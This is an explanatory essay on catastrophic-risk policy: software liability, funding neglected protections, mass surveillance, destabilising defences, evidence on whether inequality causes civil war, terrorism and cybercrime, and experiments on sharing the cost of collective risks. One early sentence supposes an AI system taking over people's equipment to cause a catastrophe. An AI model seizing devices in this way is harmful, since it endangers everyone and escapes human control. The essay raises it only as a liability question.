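Software companies have long used licence terms to avoid paying for harm caused by flaws in their products. *Software Liability* (2025) reports that the United States has put off changing this, while the European Union has acted. From 9 December 2026, the EU's new product liability rules will let people claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed data without proving that the maker was careless. The rules do not cover a business's own losses, and they exempt free software written outside commercial activity.

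Victims who never bought the product are harder to protect. In 2016 attackers took over large numbers of cameras and home routers, many of which still had their factory passwords, and used them to make Twitter, Netflix and other sites unreachable for hours. The cameras' owners hardly noticed, so they had little reason to pay for better security. Schneier, in *On IoT Devices and Software Liability*, highlights a law article that finds no clear way for such third parties to get compensation.

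Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Everyone with a computer would then have a reason to secure it. But the rule could punish victims, because a hospital whose old scanner was taken over might have to compensate the people harmed.

Liability works poorly against the largest disasters, because no company can pay more than it has. If a developer is worth £100 billion, the threat of a £2 trillion claim gives it no more reason to be careful than a £100 billion claim would. Safety standards avoid this problem because regulators can enforce them before anyone is hurt. From December 2027 the EU will require makers of connected products to provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

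Standards can go out of date, though. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin notes that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a highly capable model for $6 million. That figure covers only the final training run, not the earlier research, but a threshold based on cost would still have missed the model.

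### Paying for protection that markets neglect

Suppose better ventilation would cost a school £10,000, save it £4,000 in staff absences and save other people in the town £20,000 by preventing infections. The school won't buy it, although the town as a whole would gain £14,000. A public grant of a little over £6,000 would change the school's decision. The volunteers who maintain widely used software are in a similar position, because almost all the benefit of their work goes to strangers.

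Governments can make such grants, but Buterin worries that officials and insiders will choose badly. He has promoted quadratic funding, in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A common fund pays the part that the donations don't cover. If 100 people give £1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project gets £10,000, whereas a single donation of £100 would get it £100. The formula rewards broad support, but someone who gives £1 from each of 100 fake accounts also gets the project £10,000.

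Buterin himself says quadratic funding has become a popularity contest, in which obscure but essential software gets nothing. In his newer scheme, jurors compare two projects at a time and say which contributed more to a third. AI models estimate the comparisons the jurors had no time to make, and the organisers favour the models whose estimates best match the jurors' answers. Each juror has less to do, but the jurors still need to know which obscure programs matter.

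Sandberg warns that academic research follows funding "perhaps too readily". If funders support anything defensive, researchers will have a reason to describe their work as defensive.

### Watching for attackers

Rees expects the conflict between freedom, privacy and security to get worse because one person's actions can now harm the whole world. Societies already accept some loss of privacy for this reason, for example when DNA orders are checked. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* suggests further targeted measures, including background checks on staff at some laboratories and licences for amateur biologists. A few closely monitored companies could also make DNA for everyone, so that laboratories wouldn't need to buy their own DNA-making machines.

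These measures work only against dangers that someone has foreseen. Bostrom thinks that if an invention unexpectedly let almost anyone kill millions of people with ordinary materials, only constant surveillance of everyone in the world could reliably prevent the killing. He thinks this surveillance might have to be in place before the invention. He imagines each person wearing a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads encrypted video and sound for computers to interpret.

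Bostrom told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", only that a general defence against such inventions would need it. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique of the paper, at first treated the idea as a plan. After a reader objected, its author agreed that Bostrom was giving one reason for surveillance, to be weighed against reasons on the other side.

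*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects, much as Pinker does, that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Their rarity also makes them hard to find. If a system identified 99 per cent of the 8,000 would-be mass murderers in the earlier example, but wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 innocent people among the world's eight billion, it would flag about 7,900 would-be murderers and eight million innocent people. Investigators could narrow the list, but only by intruding on about a thousand innocent people for each would-be murderer.

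Ćirković adds that oppressive surveillance might create the attackers it is meant to stop. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth years after seeing Red Guards beat her father to death. The novel isn't evidence of how often this happens, but a system that watches everyone would give many people a grievance. The system's operators could also use it to stay in power indefinitely, which is why Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

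If a cheap weapon could destroy cities, most people would probably accept far more surveillance than they do now. But nobody has shown that such a weapon is possible, and constant surveillance would do harm from the first day. The targeted checks restrict freedom much less and already cover the materials and laboratories that worry biologists most.

### When defence alarms a rival

A missile shield protects a country from attack, but it can also help that country attack first. Suppose that two countries have 1,000 nuclear missiles each and one of them builds a shield that stops 90 per cent of incoming missiles. If its rival fires everything, 100 missiles get through. But if the country with the shield strikes first and destroys 900 of the rival's missiles, the rival can fire only 100 in return, and ten get through. A reckless leader might think ten bearable. So the rival has good reason to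 build more missiles, even if the shield's owner only wants to be safe.

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this argument in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences. Ronald Reagan later proposed a shield against long-range missiles and offered to share the technology. Mikhail Gorbachev doubted the offer, saying that the Americans wouldn't even share milking machines. In May 2025, after President Trump ordered a new missile shield, China and Russia jointly called the plan "deeply destabilising".

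Biological defence can cause the same suspicion. A country that has secretly vaccinated its own people could release a disease with less fear of catching it. The treaty that bans biological weapons allows research for protection, and rivals can't easily tell this research from weapons work. In 2001 The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials described the work as defensive, but they would surely have been alarmed to find another country doing it.

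These objections apply to some defences much more than others. Clean air in schools and reusable masks do little to help a country invade its neighbour, and a government can provide them openly. The same is true of software fixes that every country receives. Governments can therefore reduce the danger by favouring defences that rivals can inspect or share, though this won't help when they want to keep the most effective defence secret.

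### What defence leaves unchanged

Some critics think technologists expect too much from better defences, since wars have political causes. Sandberg describes the Mohists, a school of philosophers in ancient China who aimed to make aggressive war impractical. They tried to persuade rulers not to attack their neighbours and taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege. The wars continued until 221 BC, when one state, Qin, had conquered all the others.

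A supporter of defence can reply that diplomacy has limits too, since no treaty will reassure the fanatic whom Rees fears. But better defences mostly reduce an attacker's chance of success or the damage that follows. They do little to reduce the number of people who want to attack.

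## Do large gaps between rich and poor lead to violence?

Rees thinks global inequality could increase the number of people who want to attack. Poverty makes civil war more likely, and so do wide income gaps between ethnic groups within a country. There is much less evidence that gaps between countries lead people in poor countries to attack rich ones.

In 2020 Rees told The National that growing inequality was a "recipe for global instability". Inequality could cause violence because people resent what others have, because a poor government is too weak to stop rebels, or because robbing rich people is profitable. Only the first involves a grievance, and each would need a different remedy.

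### Civil war and personal incomes

In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), the political scientist Ted Gurr argued that people turn to violence when they get less than they think they deserve, a gap he called relative deprivation. His critics replied that every society contains frustrated people but few have civil wars, so frustration can't explain which ones do.

Collier and Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, tested whether inequality leads to civil war, using 79 wars that began between 1960 and 1999. They counted a conflict as a civil war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year in combat and each side suffered at least 5 per cent of the deaths. They divided each country's history into five-year periods and compared those in which a war broke out with those that stayed peaceful. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one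 person has everything.

| Average for the country | Periods in which war broke out | Peaceful periods |
|---|---:|---:|
| Income per person | $1,645 | $4,219 |
| Boys in secondary school | 30% | 44% |
| Income inequality (Gini) | 0.410 | 0.406 |
| Inequality of land ownership (Gini) | 0.631 | 0.641 |

Countries that went to war were much poorer than the others but hardly more unequal. Inequality still had no significant effect when Collier and Hoeffler allowed for ethnic divisions, democracy and other possible causes. They concluded that opportunity to rebel explains civil wars better than grievance. A rebel leader has to pay and feed his fighters, which is cheaper where young men have little to lose by joining. In the Russian civil war, for example, soldiers deserted ten times as often in summer as in winter, because most were peasants and had a harvest to bring in. Collier and Hoeffler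 admit that low income could also be a grievance, so their figures can't fully separate opportunity from grievance. Collier and two colleagues (2009) later overturned some of the results with better data, but still argued that wars start where rebellion is feasible.

*Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) found a similar result for 1945 to 1999. On average, $1,000 less income per person was associated with 41 per cent higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year. A country near the bottom of the income range, at $573 per person, had an 18 per cent chance of civil war over a decade. At the median of $1,995 the chance was 11 per cent, and at $9,505 it was 1 per cent.

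Fearon and Laitin think income predicts civil war mainly because it reflects the strength of the state. Rebels usually start out weak, often with only a few hundred fighters, and survive by hiding in the countryside. A poor government often lacks the roads, honest police and local informants it needs to find them, and its soldiers may loot villages and drive people to the rebels. This would also explain why mountainous countries had more civil wars, and why the odds of one starting were about five times as high in a country's first two years of independence. Fearon and Laitin found no link between civil war and income inequality, as measured by the Gini coefficient, but they had inequality figures for only 108 of their 161 countries, and many of those figures were of poor quality. They claim only that there is no strong relationship.

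These results support Rees's expectation that poor regions will be less stable, but the cause seems to be poverty itself rather than the income gap with richer countries. Suppose a poor country has an average income of $1,000 and a rich one $20,000, and both double. The rich country is still 20 times as rich, and the gap grows from $19,000 to $38,000. But by Fearon and Laitin's estimate, the poor country's odds of civil war fall by nearly 30 per cent.

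### Inequality between groups

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal incomes are, but it doesn't measure which groups the poor belong to. If half the people in a country earn £1,000 a year and half earn £3,000, its Gini coefficient is 0.25. The figure is the same whether each of two ethnic groups contains as many rich people as poor, or one group has all the poor people and the other has all the rich. But only in the second case could a politician tell one group that the other has taken its share.

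The second country has group-based (or "horizontal") inequality, which is inequality between ethnic, religious or regional groups. The economist Frances Stewart argued that earlier studies missed the effect of inequality because they measured it between individuals, while groups fight most civil wars.

Few countries publish incomes by ethnic group, so Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, laid maps of where each group lives over a worldwide grid of estimated economic output. They divided each group's output per person by the national average, then looked at which groups had links to a rebellion that began between 1991 and 2005.

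Groups much richer or poorer than the average were more likely to fight. In the main model, a group with half the average income had about 2.3 times the odds of conflict that a group with average income had. If the average group had a 1 per cent chance of entering a civil war each year, the poorer group's chance would be about 2.3 per cent. Over ten years, the chances would be roughly 10 per cent for the average group and 20 per cent for the poorer one. Exclusion from national government more than tripled the odds, whatever the group's income.

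Rich groups rebel too, so resentment of the rich can't be the only motive. The Slovenes and Croats were among the wealthiest people in Yugoslavia when they fought to leave it in 1991. A rich region may think it pays too much to the rest of the country.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the main model covers only 42 outbreaks of conflict. It also leaves out groups of fewer than 500,000 people, whose incomes are hard to estimate from a map. When Cederman and colleagues included them, a group with half the average income had only about 1.4 times the odds of conflict. The method can't compare groups that live side by side, such as the Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda, and the economic data date from 1990. Still, the result held when they removed the most extreme groups, subtracted oil income or left out groups that were already fighting in 1990. They did not measure grievances directly, so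 grievances may not fully explain the link. Other factors, such as a rich region's ability to pay for an army, could also play a part.

### Terrorism

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several world leaders blamed terrorism on poverty. The economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková tested the idea in *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (2003). They compared 129 members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah who had died in action between 1982 and 1994 with Lebanese people of similar age. About 28 per cent of the fighters had been poor, compared with 33 per cent of the population. The fighters were also more likely to have attended secondary school or university, at 47 per cent compared with 38 per cent of the population.

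The sample is weaker than it looks because Krueger and Malečková had poverty data on only 50 fighters, and the difference in poverty was not statistically significant. Most of the men had died attacking military posts or in other fighting, and only three in suicide attacks. After adjusting for age and where people lived, neither schooling nor poverty had a statistically significant effect. The data therefore give no sign that poor people were more likely to join, but they don't establish that educated people were.

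Opinion polls show a similar pattern. In December 2001, 74 per cent of unemployed Palestinians supported armed attacks on Israeli targets, compared with 87 per cent of merchants, farmers and professionals and 90 per cent of students. *Education, Poverty, Political Violence and Terrorism* (Krueger and Malečková, 2002), an earlier version of the study, found that Israeli settlers who attacked Palestinians in the early 1980s mostly had well-paid occupations. Krueger and Malečková concluded that any connection between terrorism and poverty or education is "indirect, complicated, and probably quite weak", according to NBER's *Poverty and Low Education Don't Cause Terrorism*.

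This kind of comparison can mislead because terrorist groups choose among their volunteers, as the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita pointed out in 2005. If a recession raises the number of volunteers from ten to 100 and the group takes the ten best educated, the attackers will look well educated even though hardship increased the number of volunteers. Disappointed expectations may matter too. The real pay of Palestinian graduates fell by about 30 per cent between 1985 and 1988, while that of the least educated rose slightly. That period includes about the first year of the Palestinian uprising that began in December 1987. But Palestinians thought the economy was improving before the uprising of 2000, so economic decline can't explain both uprisings.

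Studies comparing different places have reached conflicting answers. Jetter, Mahmood and Stadelmann (2024), in *Income and Terrorism*, suggest that this is because the relationship is curved. Across 1,527 regions in 75 countries between 1970 and 2014, they found that terrorism rises as poor regions get richer and then falls. In a 2021 version of the paper, Jetter and colleagues put the peak at an income of about $12,800 per person, at 2005 prices and adjusted for the local cost of living, and almost two-thirds of their observations were below that level. Their explanation is that very poor places lack the money and recruits a terrorist group needs, while rich places can afford good policing.

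The study follows the same regions over time, so a lasting feature such as mountains or an old religious conflict can't produce the curve. But it has few African regions and none from Iraq or Afghanistan, and it does not measure inequality within regions. *The Changing Nonlinear Relationship between Income and Terrorism* (Enders, Hoover and Sandler, 2016) also found that attacks are concentrated in middle-income countries. The concentration moved towards poorer countries after the early 1990s, as religious fundamentalist and nationalist groups became more influential.

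Attacks that cross borders matter most for Rees's argument. According to an abstract on Enders's working-papers page, poverty has a very strong influence on domestic terrorism but only a small one on transnational terrorism. Fifteen of the 19 hijackers of September 2001 came from Saudi Arabia, which is not a poor country. Studies of inequality have concentrated on domestic terrorism. Tim Krieger and Daniel Meierrieks found in 2019 that countries with more unequal incomes had more of it, and James Piazza found in 2011 that economic discrimination against minorities had a similar effect.

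### Seeing how others live

Rees expects disaffection because people in poor countries now know from the internet what they are missing. They would become disaffected only if they compared themselves with distant foreigners and the comparison made them angry.

Surveys suggest that most people compare themselves with those near them. In a European survey from 2006–07 that Andrew Clark and Claudia Senik analysed, people most often compared their income with that of their colleagues. John Knight and his co-workers found that about two-thirds of people in a 2002 survey of rural China compared themselves mainly with neighbours or others in their village. However, both surveys came before cheap smartphones, and the European one did not offer foreigners as a separate answer. They are therefore better evidence of how people compared themselves then than of how a Nigerian student with a phone does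 in 2026.

Even when people notice foreign wealth, they may not resent it. The economist Albert Hirschman compared watching others get richer to being stuck in a traffic jam in a two-lane tunnel. When the other lane starts to move, drivers feel hopeful because they expect their turn to come soon. They become furious only if their own lane stays still for long.

Seeing a richer society does not necessarily cause unrest, as a rare test in East Germany showed. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden lived too far from the transmitters. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller compared the two groups and reported in 2009 that watching it made East Germans more satisfied with life in their country and with its government. They think that people mainly watched for entertainment, which made a dull life easier to bear. The result may not apply to people who can contact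 relatives abroad and ask what they earn.

### Migration

Rees has a stronger case about migration. Gallup polls in the early 2020s found that more than a third of adults in sub-Saharan Africa would like to move permanently to another country. Far fewer ever leave, and most Africans who emigrate go to another African country. People who want to move are also looking for a peaceful way to improve their lives, so their numbers are a poor measure of anger.

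Rees's remedy, helping Africa to prosper, could increase migration for a long time before reducing it. Michael Clemens, an economist, estimated in 2020 that emigration from a poor country rises with income until the average reaches about $10,000 a year, adjusted for local prices, and then falls. The poorest people can't afford the journey, and growth also gives people the schooling and contacts they need to find work abroad. Most countries in sub-Saharan Africa are well below that level. If average income grew by 4 per cent a year, a country starting at $4,000 would take about 23 years to reach $10,000.

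Other economists dispute this. Claas Schneiderheinze and David Benček studied changes within each country as its economy grew, and found that faster growth went with less migration to rich countries. They argue that middle-income countries send more migrants than the poorest countries because of differences other than income, such as location or history. If they are right, aid that produced growth would reduce migration sooner. Neither result is about violence, and a rise in migration would threaten stability mainly if receiving countries handled it badly.

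### Who attacks with computers?

Past biological attackers were too few, and too unlike one another, to show whether inequality matters. Cybercrime is a better test because it is common and people can easily use the internet to steal from strangers in richer countries.

The World Cybercrime Index, which Miranda Bruce and colleagues published in 2024, uses a 2021 survey of 92 specialists. The specialists named the countries where they thought the most important cybercriminals were based, and rated the offenders' impact, professionalism and technical skill.

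| Rank | Country | Score out of 100 | World Bank income group in 2025 |
|---:|---|---:|---|
| 1 | Russia | 58.4 | High |
| 2 | Ukraine | 36.4 | Upper middle |
| 3 | China | 27.9 | Upper middle |
| 4 | United States | 25.0 | High |
| 5 | Nigeria | 21.3 | Lower middle |
| 6 | Romania | 14.8 | High |
| 7 | North Korea | 10.6 | Low |
| 8 | United Kingdom | 9.0 | High |
| 9 | Brazil | 8.9 | Upper middle |
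| 10 | India | 6.1 | Lower middle |

North Korea is the only low-income country on the list. If resentment of foreign wealth were the main cause, one would expect the poorest countries to dominate it. However, the scores are experts' opinions, and experts know most about the criminals their own agencies pursue.

Technical skill and protection from prosecution better explain which countries top the list. Russia and Ukraine have many people with a good technical education and have had too few well-paid jobs for them. Russia does not extradite its citizens, and its police have mostly ignored criminals who attack only foreigners. Some ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, shuts down on computers set to the Russian language. Russian police could act when their government wanted them to, as in January 2022, when they arrested members of the ransomware group REvil after an American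 request.

Nigeria's criminals specialise in scams that require less technical skill. The gap between countries probably does matter here, because it makes stealing from richer people abroad more profitable. At 2025 exchange rates, $1,000 stolen from an American was worth more than a year's pay at Nigeria's minimum wage, which is tempting even for thieves who feel no hatred towards Americans. Some scammers are forced to take part. The United Nations human rights office estimated in 2023 that gangs were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams. Many of them had answered false job advertisements. Poverty made them easier to trap, and weak or corrupt policing let the gangs hold them.

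North Korea is very poor and very good at computer theft. United Nations investigators reported in 2024 that they were looking into 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks between 2017 and 2023, which were thought to have taken about $3 billion. In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, one of the largest thefts ever. The American and British governments also blame North Korea for WannaCry, the attack that disrupted English hospitals in 2017.

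But most North Koreans have no access to the internet, and their government works hard to hide foreign wealth from them. The government picks talented children, trains them and sends them to work as hackers. It needs foreign currency because sanctions over its nuclear weapons have cut off most of its legal exports, and the investigators say the stolen money helps pay for those weapons. Many countries are about as poor but don't steal on this scale. Sanctions and a government willing to organise the crime explain North Korea's thefts better than inequality does.

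AI could make lack of skill less of an obstacle to attackers. People who have a motive, whether greed or grievance, but can't yet act on it would then matter more, and the present ranking would be a poor guide to where attacks will come from.

### Why the results may not carry over to countries

Research on inequality between groups within a country comes closest to supporting Rees, but those groups share a government. They can fight to control it, to change how it spends taxes or to secede. Cederman and colleagues found an effect of income gaps in conflicts over territory, but not in conflicts over control of the government. Malawi already has its own territory and government, and it shares no treasury with Norway that its people could fight over. A poor country may still resent trade rules or debts, but it would have to act through diplomacy, war or sabotage, and studies of civil war don't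 show how often it would choose violence.

World trends don't show whether inequality leads to violence either. The income gap between countries, weighted by population, has narrowed since about 1990. Yet the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted more conflicts involving a government in 2024 than in any earlier year since its records began in 1946. There is only one worldwide level of between-country inequality each year, and too many other things change at the same time for anyone to isolate its effect.

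Comparing pairs of countries would be a better test. If income gaps lead to violence, people from one country should attack another more often as the gap between the two countries grows, after allowing for wars, alliances and colonial history. Researchers would need to know where attackers, including those who failed, came from, what they earned and why they acted. Records of terrorism often lack these details, and computer criminals hide their location. Researchers would also need surveys that ask the same people in poor countries, year after year, whether they compare themselves with foreigners and whether they think violence against foreigners is justified.

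## Does inequality make it harder for countries to cooperate against shared risks?

Even if inequality between countries does not lead to violence, it could stop them from cooperating against dangers they share. The effect depends on what they are trying to provide. Inequality can make a new vaccine more likely, because a rich country may gain enough to pay for one alone. But it makes outbreaks harder to catch early, because they may start in countries too poor to detect them quickly. When countries must share a large cost, experiments give mixed results on the effect of inequality, and much of the difficulty is agreeing how much each should pay.

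### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

A global public good, such as containing a pandemic, benefits every country, whether or not it helped pay. Each country therefore has a reason to free ride by letting others pay. Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that supply can depend on contributions in other ways that matter in practice.

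Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each owner builds the sea wall along his own piece of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the island's protection is a weakest-link good, set by the owner who builds least. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough. With other goods, such as cuts in greenhouse gases, the result depends on everyone's combined effort.

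Barrett (2007), an economist, applied these types to relations between countries and treated mutual restraint separately, since there states have to agree on what they will not do. Protection against dangerous technology includes all of them:

| Protection | Closest type | Effect of inequality between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a vaccine | Best-shot | Can help, because one rich country may pay. Making and delivering enough doses takes total effort. |
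| Detecting outbreaks | Weakest-link | Harmful where a disease starts far from a good laboratory. |
| Laboratory safety | Mostly weakest-link | Harmful if a laboratory does risky work without money for precautions. |
| Writing a software patch | Best-shot | Little, because one good patch serves every country. |
| Installing the patch | Total effort | Harmful where owners can't pay anyone to do it. |
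| Restraint in AI development | Mutual restraint | Can help while only a few countries are able to build the most advanced systems. |

Every laboratory adds some risk, so laboratory safety is not a pure weakest-link good, but one careless laboratory can account for most of the danger. Suppose 99 laboratories each have a one in 100,000 chance a year of releasing a dangerous virus, and one careless laboratory has a one in 100 chance. The total risk is about 1.1 per cent a year. Halving the careless laboratory's risk cuts the total to about 0.6 per cent, while halving the risk at all 99 others cuts it only to about 1.05 per cent. The careless laboratory need not be in a poor country, since the last person to die of smallpox caught it in Birmingham, England.

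Restraint in AI development is easier when few countries have to agree. If each country that could build a dangerous system has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, and they decide independently, there is a 73 per cent chance that three countries will all hold back, but only a 12 per cent chance that twenty will. In practice their decisions would not be independent, because the leading countries are rivals, and one that suspects another of cheating has a reason to cheat too.

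Free riding also varies with the type of good. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that it would be least common with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly supported this. An islander who skimps on his sea wall floods his own house, but the owner of a missile battery can rely on his neighbour to shoot down an incoming missile. This is encouraging for outbreak detection if the problem is unwillingness, but a government that can't afford laboratories will leave everyone exposed even if it wants to help.

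### Can one rich country pay for everyone?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that inequality can help a group get a public good, because a member who gains enough from it will pay the whole cost. The others then benefit without paying, which Olson described as the small exploiting the great.

Suppose a vaccine programme costs £10 billion and would bring ten countries £40 billion in total benefits. If each country would gain £4 billion, none will pay for it alone, so they have to negotiate. If one rich country would gain £22 billion and the others £2 billion each, the rich country comes out £12 billion ahead even if nobody else contributes. In 2020 the American government committed more than $10 billion to developing and buying COVID-19 vaccines, mainly to protect Americans. People in many other countries later received some of the same vaccines,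 but they had to wait. A rich country that pays for a vaccine has little reason to buy doses for the rest of the world before it buys its own.

Money from rich countries is not enough when people in poor countries have to act themselves. The final campaign against smallpox, which began in 1967, cost about $300 million, roughly a third of which came from abroad. This was a bargain for the United States, which had been spending about $150 million a year to protect itself against a disease it no longer had. But local health workers still had to find the last patients in Ethiopia and Somalia, and a government could have kept the disease alive by refusing to admit the searchers. Olson's argument works for weakest-link goods only if the rich country can pay to get the necessary work done abroad.

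### A game about sharing the cost

Many dangers are too expensive for any one country to prevent. Economists and biologists study this problem with the collective-risk game. Six players start with a total of 240 euros and together have to give up 120. If they fall short, there is a 90 per cent chance that everyone loses whatever they have left.

If each player starts with 40 euros, the obvious solution is for each to give 20 and keep 20. That is far better than giving nothing, which leaves an average of only four. But if three players have 60 and three have 20, there are several reasonable ways to divide the cost:

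| Rule | Each rich player gives | Each poor player gives | Rich player keeps | Poor player keeps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone pays the same amount | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Everyone pays the same proportion | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Everyone ends up with the same amount | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Nobody pays | 0 | 0 | 6 on average | 2 on average |

Poor players would rather gamble than pay 20, because they would have nothing left to protect. Any deal in which they pay less than 18 and the rich pay the rest leaves all six better off than failure. The players therefore share an interest in reaching a deal but disagree about which one is fair. If they argue for too long or each side waits for the other to pay, they can lose nearly everything.

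More extreme inequality would remove the argument over who pays. In Olson's case, where one player might have 190 euros and the other five ten each, the rich player could pay all 120 and keep 70, compared with an average of 19 if nobody paid. A moderate gap may therefore be worse for cooperation than either equality or a huge gap, at least where money is all that's needed.

### What happened when people played it

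Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, introduced the game with groups of six students who had 40 euros each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put zero, two or four euros towards the target of 120. When the risk of losing everything was 90 per cent, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50 per cent, where paying and gambling were worth the same on average, one of ten did. At 10 per cent none did, which was sensible because a player who gambled could expect to keep 36 euros. Half the groups failed at the highest risk even though everyone was equally rich and had a clear interest in paying, so inequality can't be the only obstacle.

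Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, then tested inequality with 240 students in Magdeburg, using a 50 per cent risk. For the first three rounds, a computer decided what everyone paid. In the unequal groups it took 12 euros from each of three players and nothing from the others, so the poor entered the fourth round with 28 euros and the rich with 40. Players in some groups could also announce how much they planned to give, twice during the game, but they did not have to keep these promises.

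Without promises, five of the ten equal groups reached the target, compared with two of the ten unequal ones. With promises, seven equal groups and six unequal ones reached it. Promises seem to have removed most of the unequal groups' disadvantage, but neither the drop from five to two nor the rise from two to six is statistically significant by the usual standard. If inequality made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap as large as five against two about a third of the time.

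In the fourth round, the first in which they had a choice, rich players in successful groups gave an average of 3.17 euros, while those in failing groups gave 2.06. By the end, rich and poor players in successful groups had paid about 20 euros each, which erased the rich players' initial advantage. In failing groups, the poor had paid 18.17 euros each and the rich 12.83. This doesn't prove that early generosity caused success, because Tavoni and colleagues did not randomly assign who would be generous, and groups that pay more early are already closer to the target. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the poor players but only 62 per cent of the rich agreed that the rich should have paid more in the rounds where they had a choice.

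In 2011 Milinski's group published a version with richer and poorer players. The rich had 40 euros to spend and another 60 that they would probably lose if the group failed, while the poor had 20 to spend and 30 at risk. All eight groups of rich players reached the 120-euro target, none of the eight groups of poor players did, and about 60 per cent of the 12 mixed groups succeeded. Six poor players could reach the target only if each spent all 20 euros, so the group failed if any of them gave less.

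Poverty was clearly an obstacle here, as it was in the studies of civil war. The effect of inequality is less clear, because there were no groups in which everyone had a medium amount. The mixed groups may have done worse than the rich ones simply because they had less money.

In the same experiment, some groups also had to raise half the money by the halfway point or risk smaller losses. Rich players in mixed groups then gave more than those in all-rich groups, and they made up for poor players who gave little. An early deadline may therefore encourage the rich to act. A larger experiment casts doubt on this, though its players had equal wealth. *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, by Milinski and Innocenti, reports that early losses did not make groups of students in Nottingham any more likely to reach the final target. About a third of the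 540 students gave less than an equal share, mostly from the first round. The others usually covered the shortfall, but this was almost impossible when four or five of a group's six members gave too little.

### Mixed results on unequal wealth

In *Challenging Conventional Wisdom*, Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019) found no significant difference in success rates between equal groups and groups in which half the players had 48 euros and half had 32. In most of the unequal groups that succeeded, players paid in proportion to their wealth. When players had equal wealth but some would lose more of it in a disaster, groups succeeded more often than when everyone faced the same loss.

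They also collected earlier results. Burton-Chellew and colleagues found in 2013 that inequality reduced success, and that the worst combination was for poor players to face a higher risk of disaster than rich ones. This resembles the position of many poor countries. Brown and Kroll found in 2017 that unequal groups did no worse:

| Experiment | Equal groups that succeeded | Unequal groups that succeeded |
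|---|---:|---:|
| Tavoni and colleagues, without promises | 50% | 20% |
| Tavoni and colleagues, with promises | 70% | 60% |
| Burton-Chellew and colleagues | 87% | 62% |
| Brown and Kroll, fixed risk | 60% | 70% |
| Brown and Kroll, risk that depends on how much the group pays | 25% | 55% |

Differences in design may explain some of the disagreement. In Magdeburg, the poor players had a specific complaint because they had already paid and the rich had not. Waichman and colleagues' players had no such history. The risks in their experiment were also set so that only one division of the cost, 24 euros from each rich player and 16 from each poor one, left nobody worse off on average than if nobody had paid. With only one workable deal, the players had less to argue about. The gap between rich and poor players was also one and a half to one, far smaller than the income gap between rich countries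 and sub-Saharan Africa.

Olson's prediction that the small will exploit the great does not always hold either. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes an experiment in which the six members of a group started with 20 to 60 euros, and the poorer ones contributed a larger share of their money. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also reports that the poor contributed disproportionately. A likely reason is that equal payments of two euros per round look fair, but over ten rounds they use up all the money of a player who started with 20 euros and only a third of the money of one who started with 60.

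### When the poor can do more with the money

Players in most of these games differ only in wealth, but countries also differ in how much protection they can buy with a given sum. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, varied both wealth and productivity, using a mathematical model and an experiment. Their game has no target or disaster. Contributions grow in value, more for productive players than for others, and the group shares the result. The group did best when the more productive players had more money, and cooperation quickly broke down when those players had less.

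A two-player example shows why. Each euro Anna contributes grows to 1.9 euros, each euro Ben contributes grows to 1.3, and they split the total equally. If Anna has 75 euros, Ben has 25 and both contribute everything, the total is 175 euros and each receives 87.50, so both gain. If Anna has 25 and Ben has 75, the total is 145 and each receives 72.50. Ben would do better to keep his 75 euros, so he has no reason to cooperate, and Anna can achieve little without him.

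Outbreak detection probably resembles the second case. Rich countries have most of the money, but an extra £1 million is likely to buy more warning in a region with hardly any laboratories than in one with hundreds. Unlike Ben, a rich country can give some of its money to a poorer one to spend.

*It's not just Charity* (Kempa, 2025) describes an experiment with almost 1,000 participants on transfers from rich to poor. They played in groups of four, in which the rich players had high costs of cutting emissions and the poor had low ones. If a group missed its target, players faced a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. Letting the rich vote to give money to the poor raised a group's chance of reaching the target by more than 20 percentage points. Even the rich players ended up better off on average, because the lower risk of disaster was worth more to them than the money they gave away.

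In the full study, Greiff and Kempa's *Avoiding Catastrophic Climate Change* (2023), transfers not tied to climate action may have worked about as well as tied ones, though they bought less protection for the money. Transfers did not help in a game without a disaster to avoid, where poor players who received extra money copied the rich and kept most of it. The threat of a shared loss may persuade people to spend a transfer on protection.

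### Can students stand in for governments?

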